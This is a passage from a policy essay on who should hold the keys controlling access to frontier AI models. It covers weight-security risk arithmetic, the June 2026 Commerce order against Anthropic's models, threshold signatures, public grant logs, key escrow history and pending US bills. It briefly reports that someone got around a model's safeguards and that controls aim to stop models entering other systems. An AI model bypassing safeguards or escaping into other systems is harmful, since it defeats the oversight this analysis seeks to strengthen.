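No reliable count shows how often each kind of failure happens, so these figures are invented. Suppose that in any year a developer has a 10% chance each of a serious software fault, a lost key and betrayal by an insider, and a 0.1% chance that someone breaks its encryption mathematically. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9^3 × 0.999, or 27.2%. Mathematically unbreakable encryption would lower it to 27.1%, while halving the insider risk would lower it to about 23%.

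A practical attack on a common cryptographic method, however, would expose everyone who still uses it at once, rather than the single company exposed by a lost key. That justifies a coordinated migration even if the yearly risk is small. Over the next year or two, a developer is still more likely to lose its weights through software faults, stolen keys or insiders, particularly if OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 as reported. The secret attack methods are now worth stealing as well, a risk that CBS News raises in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

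Soghoian warns that a rushed migration to new encryption will be more expensive than a planned one and may take important systems offline. The migration also means installing a lot of new code, which may contain another serious flaw like Heartbleed. Large cloud companies have the staff to test such changes, and many of their customers will get the new encryption without doing anything. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines has to find the old encryption methods in its equipment, replace them and check the result, and a mistake could leave the hospital more exposed than before.

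## Who holds the keys

If no one can break the encryption, whoever has the keys can refuse access to anyone. A developer that can cut off a poisoner mid-conversation can cut off a newspaper or a competitor in the same way. The keyholder may also be hacked, give in to pressure or turn out to be malicious.

Developers are attractive targets. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, a leading intelligence agency could probably break into either. It could also approach the people in charge. Nvidia would be one of the keyholders under any chip permit scheme, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang told Congress that he had not known, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin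 and Ford, 2026).

### The order of 12 June

Pressure can also come from the keyholder's own government. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no practical way to sort customers by nationality on a shared service, so it switched both models off for everyone. By several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

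The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the warning came from a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, and neither side described any technical changes. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 came back only for vetted American organisations.

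Outsiders can't tell whether the government overreacted, because it published no evidence and Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down. Anthropic held all the cryptographic keys throughout, but this made no difference, because a government that can give a keyholder orders controls how the keys are used. The government stopped the service in an evening and took almost three weeks to let it resume.

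The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Such checks would have spared American customers the shutdown, but they would also make similar orders easier to issue in the future.

### Four possible keyholders

| Keyholder | Accountability | Speed | Exposure to abuse | Acceptability to rival states |
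|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | To its owners and the courts; little to the public | Minutes | Insiders, thieves, commercial pressure, orders from its government | Low |
| Government | To voters, legislators and judges, where these work; weak when orders are secret | Hours to stop a model; weeks or more to approve one | Favouritism, surveillance, punishment of critics | Very low |
| International body | To its member states | Probably months | Vetoes, political bargaining, spies among the staff | Highest, if rivals have a real say |
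| Several parties jointly | Each can expose the others | Hours to days | Enough holders have to collude or fall | Moderate, if some holders are neutral |

A developer sees the requests and can react first, so it will probably always make the everyday decisions. The question is who can overrule it. Courts give some protection against a government. In March 2026 the US defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge later paused the designation. But a court case takes longer than the hours Anthropic took to comply in June.

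No international body holds such keys today, and the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests how hard it would be to create one. An American company can refuse a terrorist access to its model without any agreement between rival countries, but an agreement is needed if the terrorist could download an equally capable Chinese model instead.

### Three signatures out of five

Several parties can share a key so that none can use it alone. Under threshold authorisation, a system acts only when at least *k* of *n* parties have signed the request. For example, a developer, its government, a foreign safety institute, a university and an auditor could each hold one share, and any three of them could approve a request.

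The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key like this in 1979. For three of five, the owner picks a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each party one point on the curve. Suppose the secret is 7 and the curve is

*y* = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*².

The parties get the values for *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points determine a parabola, so the first three parties can calculate the secret as 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. With only two points, a parabola can be found for any possible secret. In a real system, which uses remainders after division by a large prime number, two parties therefore learn nothing about the secret.

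Whoever puts the key back together could keep a copy. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each party compute part of a signature from its own share. A program then combines any three parts into one valid signature. The parties can also generate the shares together at the start, so nobody ever has the whole key.

Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has an independent 5% chance of compromise in a year. The chance that attackers control at least three of the five shares is

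10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.12%,

where 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five. If each holder is available 90% of the time, the same calculation with 0.9 in place of 0.05 gives a 99% chance of reaching three. Other thresholds give these results:

| Signatures needed | Attackers control enough shares | Enough holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 99.999% |
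| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

With a single keyholder, the chance of theft is 5% and the chance that a legitimate request goes through is 90%, both worse than when any three of five keyholders must sign. Requiring all five signatures would make theft almost impossible but would block four in ten legitimate requests.

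These figures no longer hold if the holders share a weakness, and even separate companies may rent from the same cloud provider. Suppose all five holders run the same signing software, and there is a 2% chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it and uses it against all of them. The chance of compromise rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%. If three holders are in one country, and there is a 5% chance that its government orders them to sign, the chance of compromise is above 5%, no better than with a single holder.

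The internet's address system has worked in a similar way since 2010. ICANN, which coordinates it, keeps the key that signs the system's top level in two guarded buildings. Staff at each building can use the key only when at least three of seven outside volunteers are present. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed a scheduled use of the key by days. The volunteers come from many countries, but both buildings are in the United States, so American courts have jurisdiction over both.

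ICANN normally holds its ceremonies four times a year, while a popular model answers requests every second. Joint signatures therefore suit rare decisions, such as moving the weights to a new data centre, changing what the classifier looks for, or opening the most dangerous tier to a new organisation. Suspending access needs a different rule, because a stolen account can do a lot of damage before three people can sign. One holder could suspend access for, say, 72 hours, after which the suspension would lapse unless two others agreed to extend it. An order like the one in June would then have needed their agreement to last any longer.

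### Making secret grants visible

Three key holders might still quietly approve access for a friendly intelligence agency. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for web addresses, have had a similar problem. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a false certificate for Google, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran. Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. The main browsers now reject most certificates that come without evidence of logging, so a forger usually has to log a false certificate publicly for it to work.

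A log of access grants could work the same way. The log's operator computes a fingerprint of each entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one is left, which it signs and publishes. For four entries the final value is

*R* = H(H(H(*e*₁), H(*e*₂)), H(H(*e*₃), H(*e*₄))).

Changing or removing any entry changes *R*. To prove that *e*₃ is in the log, the operator must supply only two other fingerprints, H(*e*₄) and the one for the first pair. In a log with a million entries, a proof takes 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. The server that runs the model would accept a grant only if it came with such a proof.

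The log doesn't have to name customers. An entry can show the date, the level of access and the parties that signed, with a cryptographic hash of the customer's name and a random value in place of the name. An auditor can ask for the name to be revealed. Leaving names out also avoids publishing a list of targets for thieves.

Logging exposes a secret grant only if someone checks the log. A dishonest operator could also show one version of the log to auditors and another to the server, so people who monitor the log have to compare the values of *R* they receive. The system also works only if the server runs the approved software. Anyone who has copied the weights can run them elsewhere without creating a log entry.

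### What key escrow taught

Governments have sought access to encryption keys before. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would split a copy of each chip's unique key into two halves and store one at NIST and the other at the Treasury. Investigators with legal authorisation could get both halves and combine them to decrypt a suspect's calls.

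To make this possible, the chip sent an extra block of data with each call, containing the call's key in encrypted form. A 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop callers from sending a fake block. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a caller could try random blocks until one passed. With only 65,536 possible checksums, he estimated that the search would take about 42 minutes on average. The caller could then use the chip's strong encryption without the police being able to decrypt the call.

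Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip. The administration then offered looser export rules to companies that built in a way to recover keys, but it dropped most of the export restrictions by 2000. The idea has returned several times since. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers after reports that Britain had secretly ordered it to provide access.

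Cryptographers have made much the same case against escrow since the 1990s. A store of spare keys attracts attackers, the added components introduce more mistakes, and once one government has access, others will demand it too. Two breaches of wiretapping systems support their case. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders turned on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's network and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and reached systems that carried out court-ordered wiretaps.

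How far the critics' case against escrow applies to AI depends on whether one key is enough to unlock the weights or the prompts. If the developer and the government each hold a key that works alone, the arrangement is escrow and the critics' case applies in full. With a 5% chance of compromise for each key, an attacker has a 9.75% chance of getting in (1 − 0.95^2). If both have to sign, that chance falls to 0.25% (0.05^2), but the two are available together only 81% of the time, and the government gains a veto.

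The critics' point about other governments also applies to a required signature. If the United States can require one, so can the European Union, India and China. If five governments each approved a grant 90% of the time, a company would get all five approvals only 59% of the time, as in the table, and the government least willing to approve would decide which grants went through.

### Concentration, exclusion and profit

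The most serious objection to access controls is that they can end up shutting out people who are merely inconvenient rather than dangerous. Some of the likely keyholders share this worry. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive fears a handful of companies or people could control AI. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, it warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime. Keeping every capable model from every malicious actor might well require one too, since the controls would have to cover private computers.

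The best way to limit the keyholder's power is to keep the restrictions narrow. Most people never need help with attack programs or dangerous viruses, so a system that refuses only those requests gives its keyholder little power over ordinary life. Joint signatures and public logs would make it harder to expand the restrictions secretly. A determined government with a majority in parliament could still expand them by law, but it would be better for it to have to do so openly.

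Identity checks and approved lists also exclude legitimate users. After the June order, the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American companies and agencies, so a hospital in Nairobi or a university in Lima could not be among them. Hatz reports the criticism that controls run by a "club" of advanced states risk dividing the world into haves and have-nots, as critics say the nuclear regime did.

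Those who favour restrictions can reply that people without access may still benefit. When an approved researcher finds a flaw in a browser, the repair also protects users in Nairobi. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz also reviews, proposes that member states share the benefits of AI widely while restricting non-members' access to key inputs. The reply is weaker for needs that the members do not share. Nobody in California is likely to spend scarce model time on a Kenyan water company's software, and the company's own staff can't do so without access. Reserving places for researchers from poorer countries, vetted by a local university or regional body, would help more than a promise of shared benefits.

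Companies that sell access to closed models also gain financially if governments come to fear open ones, and security firms gain if governments demand audits. Even the companies' restraint has drawn suspicion, since plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

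A profit motive is a reason to check a claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. AISI sells no models, and its tests support much of what the companies say about hacking. The companies' claims about biology have less independent support. Disclosure also helps. Gekker and colleagues state which of their recommendations could bring business to their firms. RAND gave that statement to reviewers with no stake in the outcome and asked them to look for bias.

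### Who decides now

For the most part, developers still decide for themselves. They set the capability thresholds, choose the tiers of trusted access and pick the level of weight security, and they can change all three, as Anthropic did with its CB-2 threshold. The rules around them differ in what they cover:

| Rule | Who may use a model | Protection of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own policies | Yes | Yes, at a level the developer chooses |
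| White House accord | No | Not specifically |
| EU AI Act | Indirectly | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | Disclosure of the developer's measures |
| State audit laws | No | Only if auditors examine it |
| US export controls | Yes, by nationality | Possible, but no general rule in force |

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026. The voluntary accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. The controls should stop models from getting into other people's systems in unintended ways, which would address a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but they do not determine who can access the models. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of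 AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must reduce serious risks and adequately protect the model, including its weights, and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not list permitted users, but the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the accompanying code of practice gives limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard.

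In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan that includes how they protect unreleased model weights. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out the law will matter far beyond the state. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois requires safety audits and that new California laws set up a process for validating AI auditors. An auditor can find that a company screens its customers poorly, but cannot decide which customers the company accepts.

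Federal law offers few options between a voluntary scheme and an emergency order. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers to deny access to all foreigners.

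Several bills would replace this with a formal second signature. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, extendable by 30, and would let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would make blocking a release harder. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains, only the Commerce Department could block one, it would have to persuade a federal judge, and the model would have to pose a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

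Anthropic's version would protect best against an arbitrary order, because a judge is a real check. It is also what one would expect a developer to write, since it would override some state laws and leave a model on sale while the government gathered evidence. Hashim and colleagues consider another bill, the SAFE AI Act, the strongest current proposal. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law.
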